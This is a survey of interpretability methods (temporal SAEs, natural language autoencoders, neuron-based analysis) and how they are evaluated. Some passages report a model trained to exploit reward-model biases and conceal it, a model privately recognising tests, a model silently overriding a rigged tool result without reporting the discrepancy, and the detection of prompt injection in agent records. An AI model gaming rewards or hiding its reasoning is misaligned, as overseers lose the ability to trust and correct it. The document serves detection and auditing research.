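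To test this more directly, Lubana and colleagues split the activations for a story into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, each with about half the signal's energy. They measured how closely the similarities between tokens in each part matched those in each kind of code, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicted codes scored 0.75 for the slow part and 0.18 for the fast part, while novel codes scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard SAEs scored about 0.35 and 0.54.

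Some of this follows from the design, because the attention layer averages over earlier tokens, and an average over many tokens changes slowly whatever they are. A plain moving average of the activations would also resemble their slow part, so it would be the natural comparison. The results on events within stories are harder to explain by averaging. In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with abrupt changes of event, the predicted codes were much more alike within an event than across events, so they must change fairly quickly at the boundaries. Standard SAE codes tended to group tokens by word, putting one "and" with another from elsewhere in the story.

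The researchers also used garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misread at first. In "The old man the boat", most people first take "the old man" to be a person, but "man" is the verb. Grouping the tokens by the similarity of their predicted codes gave the correct analysis, while standard SAE codes gave the misleading one. They also compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They reasoned that a model can't settle the analysis before it reaches the object, so the verb should be about as similar to the subject in both versions, and more similar to the object than to the subject. For the predicted codes, the similarity between verb and subject was 0.47 in one version and 0.44 in the other. For a BatchTopK SAE, it was 0.05 and 0.44.

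This comparison is weaker than it looks. Every kind of code, including the standard ones, put the verb closer to the object, so that condition doesn't favour any of them. A code that ignored grammar could also easily give the same similarity between verb and subject in both versions.

In a task that traces a walk through a grid of words, a plot of the predicted codes showed the grid clearly, while plots of the other codes showed it only partly. Lubana and colleagues then edited the last token's position in the plot of predicted codes to match another word's. For four of the nine words, the model's predictions changed as the grid implied they should. Editing the novel codes also worked for two of those four words, but editing standard SAE codes didn't work.

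The edits are better evidence than the plot because the analyser's attention layer mixes earlier tokens into the current one, and Arditi showed that this mixing alone can produce a grid.

A result on chat may be more useful for understanding long conversations. In a plot of 1,000 conversations, only the predicted codes cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, even though the researchers had trained the analyser on a model without chat training. If the reversals in conversations about chakras depend on who is asserting what, the predicted codes are a good place to look for the cause because they differ by speaker.

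### Temporal SAEs

A simpler approach is to leave the encoder alone and change only the prior, as Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) do in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that some properties of a text, such as its topic, stay much the same from one token to the next, while others, such as part of speech, change all the time. They reserve 20% of a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the steady, high-level properties. The training loss is

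‖x_t − D_H h_t‖² + ‖x_t − Dz_t‖² + αC

D_H contains the high-level columns, and h_t is their part of the code. The first term makes the high-level features rebuild as much of the activation as they can by themselves, and the second lets the other features fill in the rest. The constant α sets the weight of C, which encourages steadiness. For N pairs of adjacent tokens, mostly from different texts, it is

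C = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( e^s(i,i) / Σⱼ e^s(i,j) )

Here s(i,j) is the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the current token in pair i and that of the previous token in pair j. (The full version adds the same expression with the current and previous tokens swapped.) C is small if one can tell from the codes which token came just before which. Suppose there are two pairs, and a token's code has a similarity of 0.9 with the code of its true predecessor and 0.1 with that of the other candidate. The fraction is then 0.69, and the token contributes 0.37 to the average. If all the codes were identical, the fraction would be 0.5 and the contribution 0.69, so training can't minimize C by making the features constant.

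After training, the encoder still computes each code from a single activation, using fixed columns. Context has only influenced which features the dictionary contains.

On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a BatchTopK SAE, and automatic descriptions predicted the features of both equally well. The Temporal SAE was clearly better for identifying the subject of an exam question or which question a token came from, and about as good for identifying part of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text, the most active features changed where one passage ended and the next began. Some features stayed active into the next passage, perhaps because the model still carried information about the previous one.

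They also steered the model with 30 features. When steering was equally successful at getting the feature into the output, high-level features kept the text more coherent than features from other SAEs did. Strong steering with ordinary features often made the model repeat particular words, while steering with high-level ones changed the subject.

The dictionary's designer chooses what counts as context. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the previous 25, instead of the one just before it, accuracy at identifying the source question rose by 11 percentage points and accuracy at identifying part of speech fell by 10.

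Dividing features into steady and changing ones is promising for categories that people build for a goal. A plan to hold a garage sale, for example, usually lasts for many sentences while the objects under discussion change, so a steady, high-level feature could represent the goal and the changing features could represent the objects. The model or the readout would still have to combine the two by some means other than addition.

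The division is less helpful when context changes quickly. In a description of several characters, the person a trait belongs to can change with every name, and the steadiness term discourages high-level features from following such changes. Steadiness also isn't the same as meaning. A critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), points out that a repeated word can produce a steady feature, and that an important contrast may be predictable from context. Features for concepts needn't be steady. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that in ordinary SAEs they often activate at scattered positions in a text, so it averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

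### Features that fade at different rates

A dictionary can learn during training which features should be steady, rather than having them chosen in advance. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, first checked that the model's own activations persist in this way. After a standard SAE feature switched on, later activations stayed closer than usual to its direction. The effect lasted longer in ordinary documents than in documents assembled from unrelated sentences.

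Their version gives each feature j a state that carries over from token to token:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Here a_j(t) is the strength the encoder computes from the current activation, and λ_j is a number between 0 and 1 that training sets separately for each feature. If λ_j is 0.9 and the feature switches on once at strength 10, its state is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, halving about every seven tokens. The decoder rebuilds the activation from these states, so the code depends on context while the columns stay fixed.

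Most features were fast, and a few were very slow. Fast features were relatively more active on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. The slowest 1% tracked the subject of a text nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels.

Luo and colleagues also compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B, using 16,384 features for each. The table shows how many entries of the code were active per token, and how much variance the decoder explained using only the 20 largest entries and using all of them.

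| Method | Active entries | Explained by 20 largest | Explained by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 20 | 72% | 73% |
| Temporal SAE | 20 | 68% | 70% |
| Persistent SAE | 560 | 69% | 73% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 3,678 | 29% | 62% |

Temporal Feature Analysis did worse here than in its inventors' own tests. Part of the gap may come from training, since Luo and colleagues were testing a rival method that can be hard to train, as Lubana's team found with Llama models. The number of active entries is more informative than this gap. A Persistent SAE has hundreds, but most are faint traces of earlier tokens that contribute little to the decoder's output, whereas Temporal Feature Analysis loses more than half of its explained variance without its thousands of smaller entries.

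### Directions generated from a prompt

All these methods keep the columns fixed, but some methods for steering models generate directions on demand. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network that reads a written instruction, such as one to answer in C++ syntax, and outputs a vector to add to the first model's activations. One version reads only the instruction, so each instruction always gets the same direction. Another also reads the user's request. The best version reads the first model's activations on that request, so one instruction can produce different directions in different contexts.

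A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they followed the request, followed the instruction and were fluent, and the researchers combined the three ratings into one score. On Gemma-2-2B, the three versions scored 0.37, 0.48 and 0.61 with instructions that weren't used to train the second network, while putting the instruction in the prompt scored 0.76. With instructions from training, the best version scored 0.74, while steering with SAE features scored 0.15.

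The rise from 0.37 to 0.61 suggests that the best direction for a concept depends on the text, but the way the second network was trained could also explain it. That network is a shortened copy of the language model, and Sun and colleagues trained it to make the first model produce the right answer. It could compute part of the answer from the request and put that into the vector, so the direction would change with the text even if the first model's representation of the concept did not. Vectors for the same instruction remained very similar across requests, as expected if there is a shared direction with adjustments for each text. Because the 16,000 training instructions came from the labels of features in existing SAEs, the results provide little evidence about concepts that a fixed dictionary lacks.

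A newer method, FLAS, makes the steering direction depend on where the activation already is. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which compares steering methods, describes it as learning a velocity field for each written concept. A velocity field assigns a direction of movement to every point in activation space, so steering can follow a curve. This would suit a concept like the day of the week, since moving around a circle requires constantly changing direction.

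HyperSteer and FLAS take a concept as given and push the model towards it. A dictionary has the harder task of finding which concepts an activation contains. If its columns could change freely with the text, it could rebuild any activation perfectly by making one column equal to it, but this would not show which concepts the activation contains. The columns would also be hard to label, because a label works only if something about the column stays the same across the texts on which it is active. A dictionary whose columns change with the text would therefore need a rule for how far each column may move and a reason to call it the same feature afterwards.

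### The analyser's own memory

A method that uses earlier tokens can find relations between them that the model never computes. This is a risk for Temporal Feature Analysis because its attention layer is so large. With a dictionary of this size, the layer has about a billion parameters by Luo and colleagues' count, compared with between two and three billion in all of Gemma-2-2B. When Lubana and colleagues trained the predicted part alone, it explained only 29 to 40% of the variance, which they take as a sign that the attention layer isn't too powerful. But a layer can reconstruct activations poorly and still add structure that isn't in the model.

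Even one extra number per feature makes a difference. Luo and colleagues joined sentences on four subjects and compared the slow features' states at different tokens. The average similarity was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. For the strengths that the encoder computed from each activation, before anything carried over, the difference was only 0.03. So nearly all the separation between subjects in those features came from the analyser's accumulation over the text. This isn't a problem when the aim is to find out what a passage is about, but it would mislead someone who took the state as a description of what the model represents at that token.

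Reconstruction provides some protection, because retaining something absent from the current activation usually increases the error. Luo and colleagues found that a standard SAE's earlier codes helped reconstruct later activations when they came from the same document, but not when they came from shuffled documents. However, a weak trace of something absent adds very little error, and a readout can still use it.

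The features that carry context are also harder to label. On Gemma-2-2B, automatic descriptions scored 0.89 at predicting the activity of fast features and 0.79 for slow ones. Lubana and colleagues used the standard labelling method only on their novel codes, and studied the predicted codes through plots and similarities. The difficulty of labelling removes much of the appeal of a dictionary, which was that people could see what each active entry stands for.

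Few researchers have changed activations to test whether the model uses the context these methods find. The most relevant test concerns prompt injection, where someone hides a malicious instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Luo and colleagues replayed records of an agent's work through Gemma-2-2B and asked it whether an injection had occurred. They built a direction from the slow features that best predicted an injection and added it to the model's activation at the end of the question. This made "yes" more likely, even 350 tokens after the hidden instruction, while directions from standard SAEs had small or negative effects. The analyser's memory can't explain this result, because they changed the model's own activation. But the direction combined 128 features, so the test doesn't show what any one of them does, and it measured Gemma's answer rather than the original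 agent's behaviour.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends experiments that separately vary continuity of meaning, repetition of words and new information, and that measure the effects of interventions as well as how the features are organised. One text about a garage sale could keep repeating the word "sale" after the owner has decided to keep everything, and another could make the goal of selling clear without using the word. A feature for that goal should be active only in the second text, and removing it should change which objects the model suggests selling.

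## Reading a model without a learned dictionary

Even dictionaries that use context reconstruct activations from directions fixed during training. In 2026, researchers tried two alternatives to a learned dictionary. One describes activations in ordinary English, which can express newly invented categories. The other returns to the model's own neurons. These are as fixed as a dictionary's directions, so researchers use the context to explain what each neuron is doing.

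### From an activation to a paragraph and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses and rebuilds activations, as an SAE does, but its code is a short piece of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA consists of a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the language model under study. It works like this:

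1. The researchers take an activation h from one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. They insert it into a fixed prompt, in a place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The prompt asks the verbaliser to describe it in four or five snippets of text.
3. The reconstructor reads the text without seeing h, and outputs a guess, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small on average.

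The reconstructor outputs numbers, so ordinary gradient training works. The verbaliser outputs words, which can't be changed by a tiny amount to see whether the error falls, so the researchers train it with reinforcement learning. This makes descriptions more likely if they lead to good reconstructions.

A small error doesn't guarantee readable text. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The reconstructions then explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

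The descriptions also became more informative on tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% in accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 on a classification test. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructions depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

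### Naming what no list contains

In a dictionary, the column for "heavy" adds the same direction whatever else is active. A reconstructor processes the whole description, so "heavy" can affect the activation differently in "heavy enough to hold a door open" and "too heavy to carry upstairs". The verbaliser can also write "things to sell before moving abroad" even if the phrase wasn't in its training data, much as people make up the category from words they already know. But the reconstructor is fixed after training and always gives the same activation for the same text, so any context that matters has to be in the text.

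The best evidence for this advantage comes from an audit of a model with a hidden motive. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training). They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it would put chocolate in recipes or avoid telling people to see a doctor. These behaviours have little in common except the goal of a high score.

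Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA on general text that didn't mention the Oxford study, then gave them to an AI agent that had to find the root cause of the model's behaviour. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, and it didn't reliably help the agent. With the NLA, the agent could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study.

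However, the NLA started from a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so the verbaliser's weights already contained information about the study. This isn't a problem for an auditor, because the information still came from the model's weights. But the verbaliser might have detected only the chocolate in the activation and added the connection to the study from its own weights. The description would then include information that wasn't in the activation.

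### Why a plausible description can be wrong

Descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a reference to a particular chronicle that wasn't in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

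Reconstruction is a weak check because it scores the description as a whole. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but with many exceptions. Removing a false claim also hurt more when the claim was related to the text. This makes sense, since a claim that names the wrong chronicle still helps the reconstructor identify the subject as Korean history. Similarly, "things to sell at a garage sale" could help rebuild an activation that represents only used goods and low prices, even though the model hadn't represented the goal of selling them.

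A better test is to edit the description and use the edit to change the activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit" before the model had started the second line. The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead, but the steering worked only about half the time.

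An edit like this can show that a description has picked out something the model uses, but not what to call it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They described activations at 50 random tokens in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to being tested. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never said it suspected a test. The share generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an activation representing only an artificial prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would have changed in the same way. The readout for "factual" answers had the same ambiguity, and a description in full sentences doesn't remove it.

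Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs can reveal information that a model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. They gave the model either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. The descriptions led to better answers for nearly all of the 32 ways of asking. This suggests that the activations contained information the model didn't use when asked directly, although the verbaliser, a further-trained copy of the same model, may have inferred some of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) interprets some earlier results as cases where explanations drew on the verbaliser's processing instead of the target model's.

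Better reconstruction didn't always make the descriptions more useful. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores improved over the first 100 training steps. By step 500, the descriptions had become worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind an answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. A short description has limited room, so details that help rebuild the activation can displace those an auditor wants. A further 50 steps that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate. But the judge could check only claims about the text, and the descriptions became vague when the researchers applied this reward throughout training.

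A description also may not show how an activation breaks down into parts. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, built activations by adding and subtracting others, as in the analogy king − man + woman. The descriptions mostly named the answer to the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

### Candidates that change with the prompt

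Another method still uses a list of concepts but makes a new list for each prompt. It builds on the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens estimates the average effect that changing an activation has on the model's final layer, and uses this to rank the tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to produce. It can only return individual tokens from a fixed list, so it might return "black" when the model represents a black hole.

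Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use such tokens as starting points. Their Concept Lens gives the model the original prompt and the token "black", and lets it complete the phrase in several ways. For each completed phrase, it asks the model to keep the phrase in mind while reading a neutral sentence about Paris, and gets a direction from the activations recorded there. It then ranks the phrases by how well their directions match the original activation. Because the neutral sentence is always the same, the original prompt affects which phrases are listed but not their directions.

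Gong and colleagues tested five models on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each of which required an unstated concept. The right concept was among the top ten at one or more middle layers 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with a related lens, compared with 21.7% for a method with a predefined list. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99% of cases, depending on the model and lens, so the main weakness is in proposing candidates. In one success, the model gave the same answer to two puzzles, that Noor was the youngest. For the puzzle with inconsistent premises, the method returned "contradiction between the statements", a phrase few dictionaries would include.

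If no existing phrase fits, researchers can teach the model a new word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post on work by John Hewitt and colleagues, describes how they froze a model and trained only the numbers representing one invented word, using examples of the concept. In one experiment, the examples were terse, one-sentence answers. Asked for synonyms of the new word, the model, Gemma-3-4B, suggested "lack", among others. The synonym worked, though it had looked like a mistake. When the researchers requested "a lack answer" to a question about tiramisu, they got a recipe that read "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

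So a description can be accurate, in that it produces the right behaviour, and still mislead a human reader. The new word's numbers stay the same wherever it appears, and the rest of the model adapts the word's meaning to the sentence. But someone has to supply examples of the concept first, and the researchers don't yet know when a model can describe a word it has learned this way.

### Back to neurons

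Neurons are the fixed units that dictionaries were supposed to replace. In many recent models, a neuron in an MLP reads the activation x and computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The neuron then adds a·w to the running total. Training sets the three lists of numbers g, u and w. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Because a can be positive or negative, a neuron can push the total along w or in the opposite direction, and researchers call these two directions its poles.

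A neuron resembles a dictionary entry, with a fixed rule for switching on and a fixed direction. But the model itself does this calculation, so the neuron can't be just a pattern in the data. A learned dictionary might include such a pattern, for example a "giraffe" feature when the model actually computes with size and furriness.

The multiplication also lets context reverse a neuron's effect without changing its weights. Suppose g·x is 3 for a heavy object and 0 for a light one, and u·x is 1 if the goal is to hold a door open and −1 if it is to carry things upstairs. For a toolbox, which is heavy, a is about 2.9 with the door and −2.9 with the stairs. For a photo album, which is light, a is 0 with both. If we then subtract 1 for the door and add 1 for the stairs, the toolbox scores 1.9 and −1.9, and the album −1 and 1. The toolbox's score is therefore above zero only for the door, and the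 album's only for the stairs. No weighted sum of the object's and the goal's features could produce this pattern.

Researchers turned away from neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mostly wrong. He thinks apparently unrelated responses usually grow out of one another during training. One neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

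### What a neuron does in different contexts

The next month, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

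They then traced which earlier neurons caused each neuron to activate and which later neurons used its output. They grouped cases with similar connections into modes. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters describes a mode as a context in which the neuron activates, plus a reason it does so. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their effect. One neuron responded to Colorado but also had a rare mode for tornadoes. A neuron keeps the same numbers in every mode, and the researcher works out its role from the other neurons active at the time rather than adding a new entry to a list.

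AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions on new text. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random, so the model could do well without telling Colorado from Utah. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with the strengths predicted from its description for each token. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

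All the figures for sparsity came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each must keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it kept about 4,600 neurons per layer, compared with a few dozen active features in a typical SAE code. Tigges and colleagues had also left an always-active expert out of their count. With that expert included, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%. Nobody could read the full set for each token, though an explanation of one particular answer may need far fewer neurons.

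Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the running total. They used the J-lens to read the neurons' output directions as tokens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. Someone who looked only at the prompts would probably think the neuron had two unrelated meanings, though it makes the same contribution to both answers.

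In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure measures what a neuron contributes, so a neuron that responds to many kinds of text, such as the "John" neuron, can still count as a success. A J-lens reading also consists of single tokens, so it may miss contributions that have no one-word name. Still, the result suggests that "fixed meaning" could refer to what a neuron adds, rather than to the texts it responds to or its later effects. When Hoang and colleagues removed dictionary features, the effects varied with the context. The "John" neuron adds the same thing each time, although later layers may use it differently.

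A list of neurons leaves out much of what context does, because it covers the MLPs but not the attention heads, which compare items with a question and connect Alice with France. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to share directions in the running total even if they don't in the neurons. If so, a list of neurons wouldn't be a list of what an activation contains. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), features without a neuron of their own are much harder to interpret and are probably spread over many neurons that activate together. A goal that someone has just invented may well be a feature of this kind.

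### Sentences or neurons?

An NLA keeps its two networks fixed but writes a new description for every activation, so it can name a new category directly. Neurons and their directions are also fixed, but how strongly each neuron activates and which others it works with can change. A researcher using neurons would have to recognise the new category from a combination of their roles, or build a readout that recognises it.

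Claims about neurons are easier to refute than an NLA's descriptions. The claim that a neuron contributes "John" applies to every text that activates the neuron, so a researcher can check as many texts as necessary. An NLA's description is about a single activation. A researcher can compare it with the text, look for the same claim at nearby tokens, or edit it to steer the model, but often has nothing to compare with a claim about what the model has inferred.

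An NLA also requires computation at two stages, training and use. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning of an NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token text means generating 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging neighbouring activations. Averaging helped to detect invented facts, which affected a whole stretch of text, but it hid a secret word that showed up mainly at one position.

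Neurons need no extra training, and their activations are available whenever the model runs. Describing them is a large task, since the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million, but each description can be reused on every text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons they had selected were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

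Researchers can also use free text to form a hypothesis and fixed units to test it. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum to do with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers then traced the influence of SAE features on the answer and found that one for "ends with 91", already active while the model read the question, had outweighed the tool's result.

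## Testing a dictionary against human judgements made in context

To test whether a fixed dictionary can capture flexible concepts, researchers can have people judge the same things in several contexts and check whether the dictionary's features predict their answers. Nobody seems to have published this kind of test on ad hoc categories, such as things to sell at a garage sale. The closest study predicts human ratings that depend on a stated question, but it doesn't use a dictionary. Other studies test dictionaries without giving anyone a goal.

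### Fifty-two questions about everyday things

A cheetah ranks near the top of animals for speed but closer to the middle for size. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations from the language model LLaMA3-70B reflect differences like this. The human ratings, taken from Grand and colleagues' research on word vectors, covered 52 category-property pairs, such as animals and speed.

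For each pair, they showed the model the members with the lowest and highest values as examples, then asked it to rate every member of the category. They recorded the activation just before each answer, in the second-to-last layer. They subtracted the activation for the lowest example from the activation for the highest (ant from whale, for size) to get a line, and used each animal's position along it as the predicted rating.

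Across the 52 pairs, the median rank correlation between predicted and human ratings was 0.817, and 48 of the correlations were above 0.5. The median correlation between two halves of the human raters was 0.954. The model did worst at rating clothing by age. Leaving the two examples out of the scoring lowered the model's median to 0.795. GloVe, the best of the older word vectors, did worse than the model on most pairs.

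The comparison with GloVe doesn't isolate the effect of context. GloVe can't use examples, so its lines came from pairs of opposites, as in the original research. LLaMA had the question in its prompt and also got a new line for each question, and either could explain its better predictions. The activations also came from so late in the model that they may mostly contain the rating it was about to give. LLaMA contains information about how fast cheetahs are and can use it when prompted, but we can't tell from this comparison whether a fixed list of features would capture that information.

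Xu and colleagues also conclude that the model's concepts have a structure that doesn't depend on context. They showed the model between 1 and 120 examples of matching a description to a word, then gave it descriptions of everyday objects and asked for the matching words. The similarities among the model's activations for different objects after one example correlated at 0.80 with those after 120, and the correlation rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. But the examples were random descriptions and words, which gave no reason to represent the objects differently. They probably wouldn't have changed people's judgements much either.

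These activations were worse at picking the odd one out of three objects. They matched people's choices 52.4% of the time, compared with a limit of about 67.7% set by disagreement between people. Errors were most common when people had chosen by colour, which they could see in pictures but the model had to learn from text. A dictionary can't correct this, because its codes can't contain information that is missing from the activations.

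### Typicality from overlapping features

The closest test of a dictionary uses ordinary categories. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) took human typicality ratings from a benchmark introduced in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). They put each word into the sentence "This is a ..." and listed the SAE features active on it. They calculated the similarity of two words, such as "bird" and "robin", by dividing the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one. If each word had 40 active features and they shared 20, their similarity would be 20/60, or 0.33.

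For most categories, the ranking of members by this measure had a correlation close to zero with human typicality. The main results are for Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, but larger models showed broadly the same pattern. The measure was also no better than ordinary activations at sorting words into human categories.

Simple overlap does badly here, but a readout might still work. Overlap counts every active feature equally, however strong it is, so wings matter no more than a detail of spelling. It also pools the features of all the tokens in a word. A rare bird whose name has two tokens might have 80 active features, so sharing the same 20 with "bird" would give it a similarity of only 0.2. Because the sentence never changes, the test can't show whether a goal would change the order.

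In a second experiment, Bolik and colleagues varied the context by adding up to five adjectives to a noun. Typically, 20 to 60% of the features active on the noun alone switched off, although they had expected "yellow shovel" to keep the features of "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Absorption is probably not the main cause, since SAEs designed to reduce it had similar losses. Some losses may even be appropriate, because an adjective can change more than the property it names. For example, "wooden" also changes the size people expect a spoon to be. Still, weights fitted to codes for "shovel" may not work for "rusty old shovel", let alone for a shovel in a story about a garage sale.

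### Words with two meanings

Ambiguous words are an easier test of context, because people mostly agree on which meaning a sentence requires. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a test built from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences for half of the pairs and different meanings for the rest, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in another about the space between someone's teeth. The SAE passes if the word's strongest feature is the same when the meanings match and different when they don't.

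Accuracy for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small rose with dictionary size and levelled off at around 49,000 features. The SAEs also got better at assigning different features to a word's different meanings from about the sixth of the model's 12 layers onward, so the model seems to compute a word's meaning gradually.

Other results depend on the choice of measure. Standard SAEs beat TopK ones on the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the meanings match when the features do) with recall (how often the features match when the meanings do):

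F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An SAE that ignored the sentence and always gave "space" the same strongest feature would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. One that gave the word a different strongest feature every time would have an F1 of zero, even though both would classify about half of the pairs correctly. F1 is therefore biased towards SAEs that ignore context. Minegishi and colleagues recommend considering all the measures together. They also warn that a word's strongest feature may have nothing to do with its meaning.

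A fixed list is well suited to this kind of context-dependence. Both meanings of "space" were common before anyone trained the SAE, so the SAE can have a feature for each, and the sentence only has to select one. A garage sale requires more than selecting a feature, because it puts familiar objects in a new order.

### Birds with spotted breasts

Another way to use human judgement is to start from properties that people have already labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for SAEs trained on two image models. They used photographs of birds labelled with details such as breast pattern, and photographs of everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

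For each label, they looked for a group of up to three features, at least one of which would be active whenever the label applied. They started with the best single feature, then added the one that best covered the images it had missed, and stopped when the F1 score no longer improved. Groups matched the labels better than single features did. But a weighted sum of the image model's own activations did much better than either, so a few features didn't capture much of what the model represents about these birds.

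Klotz and colleagues group features together and count a concept as present when any feature in the group is active. This suits a concept that has split into special cases, such as stripes on different kinds of bird, but works less well for combinations. In their example, "striped belly" splits into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A group containing both would also accept a bird with striped wings and a plain belly. A goal that weighs several properties against one another would be even harder to capture this way.

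They also tested whether the features respond to the details they are meant to represent. An image editor changed only one detail of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one. Suppose the group of features for "spotted" switches on in 50% of the edited pictures and off in 10%, a net change of 0.4, while the group for "plain" has a net change of −0.3. The score is the difference, 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

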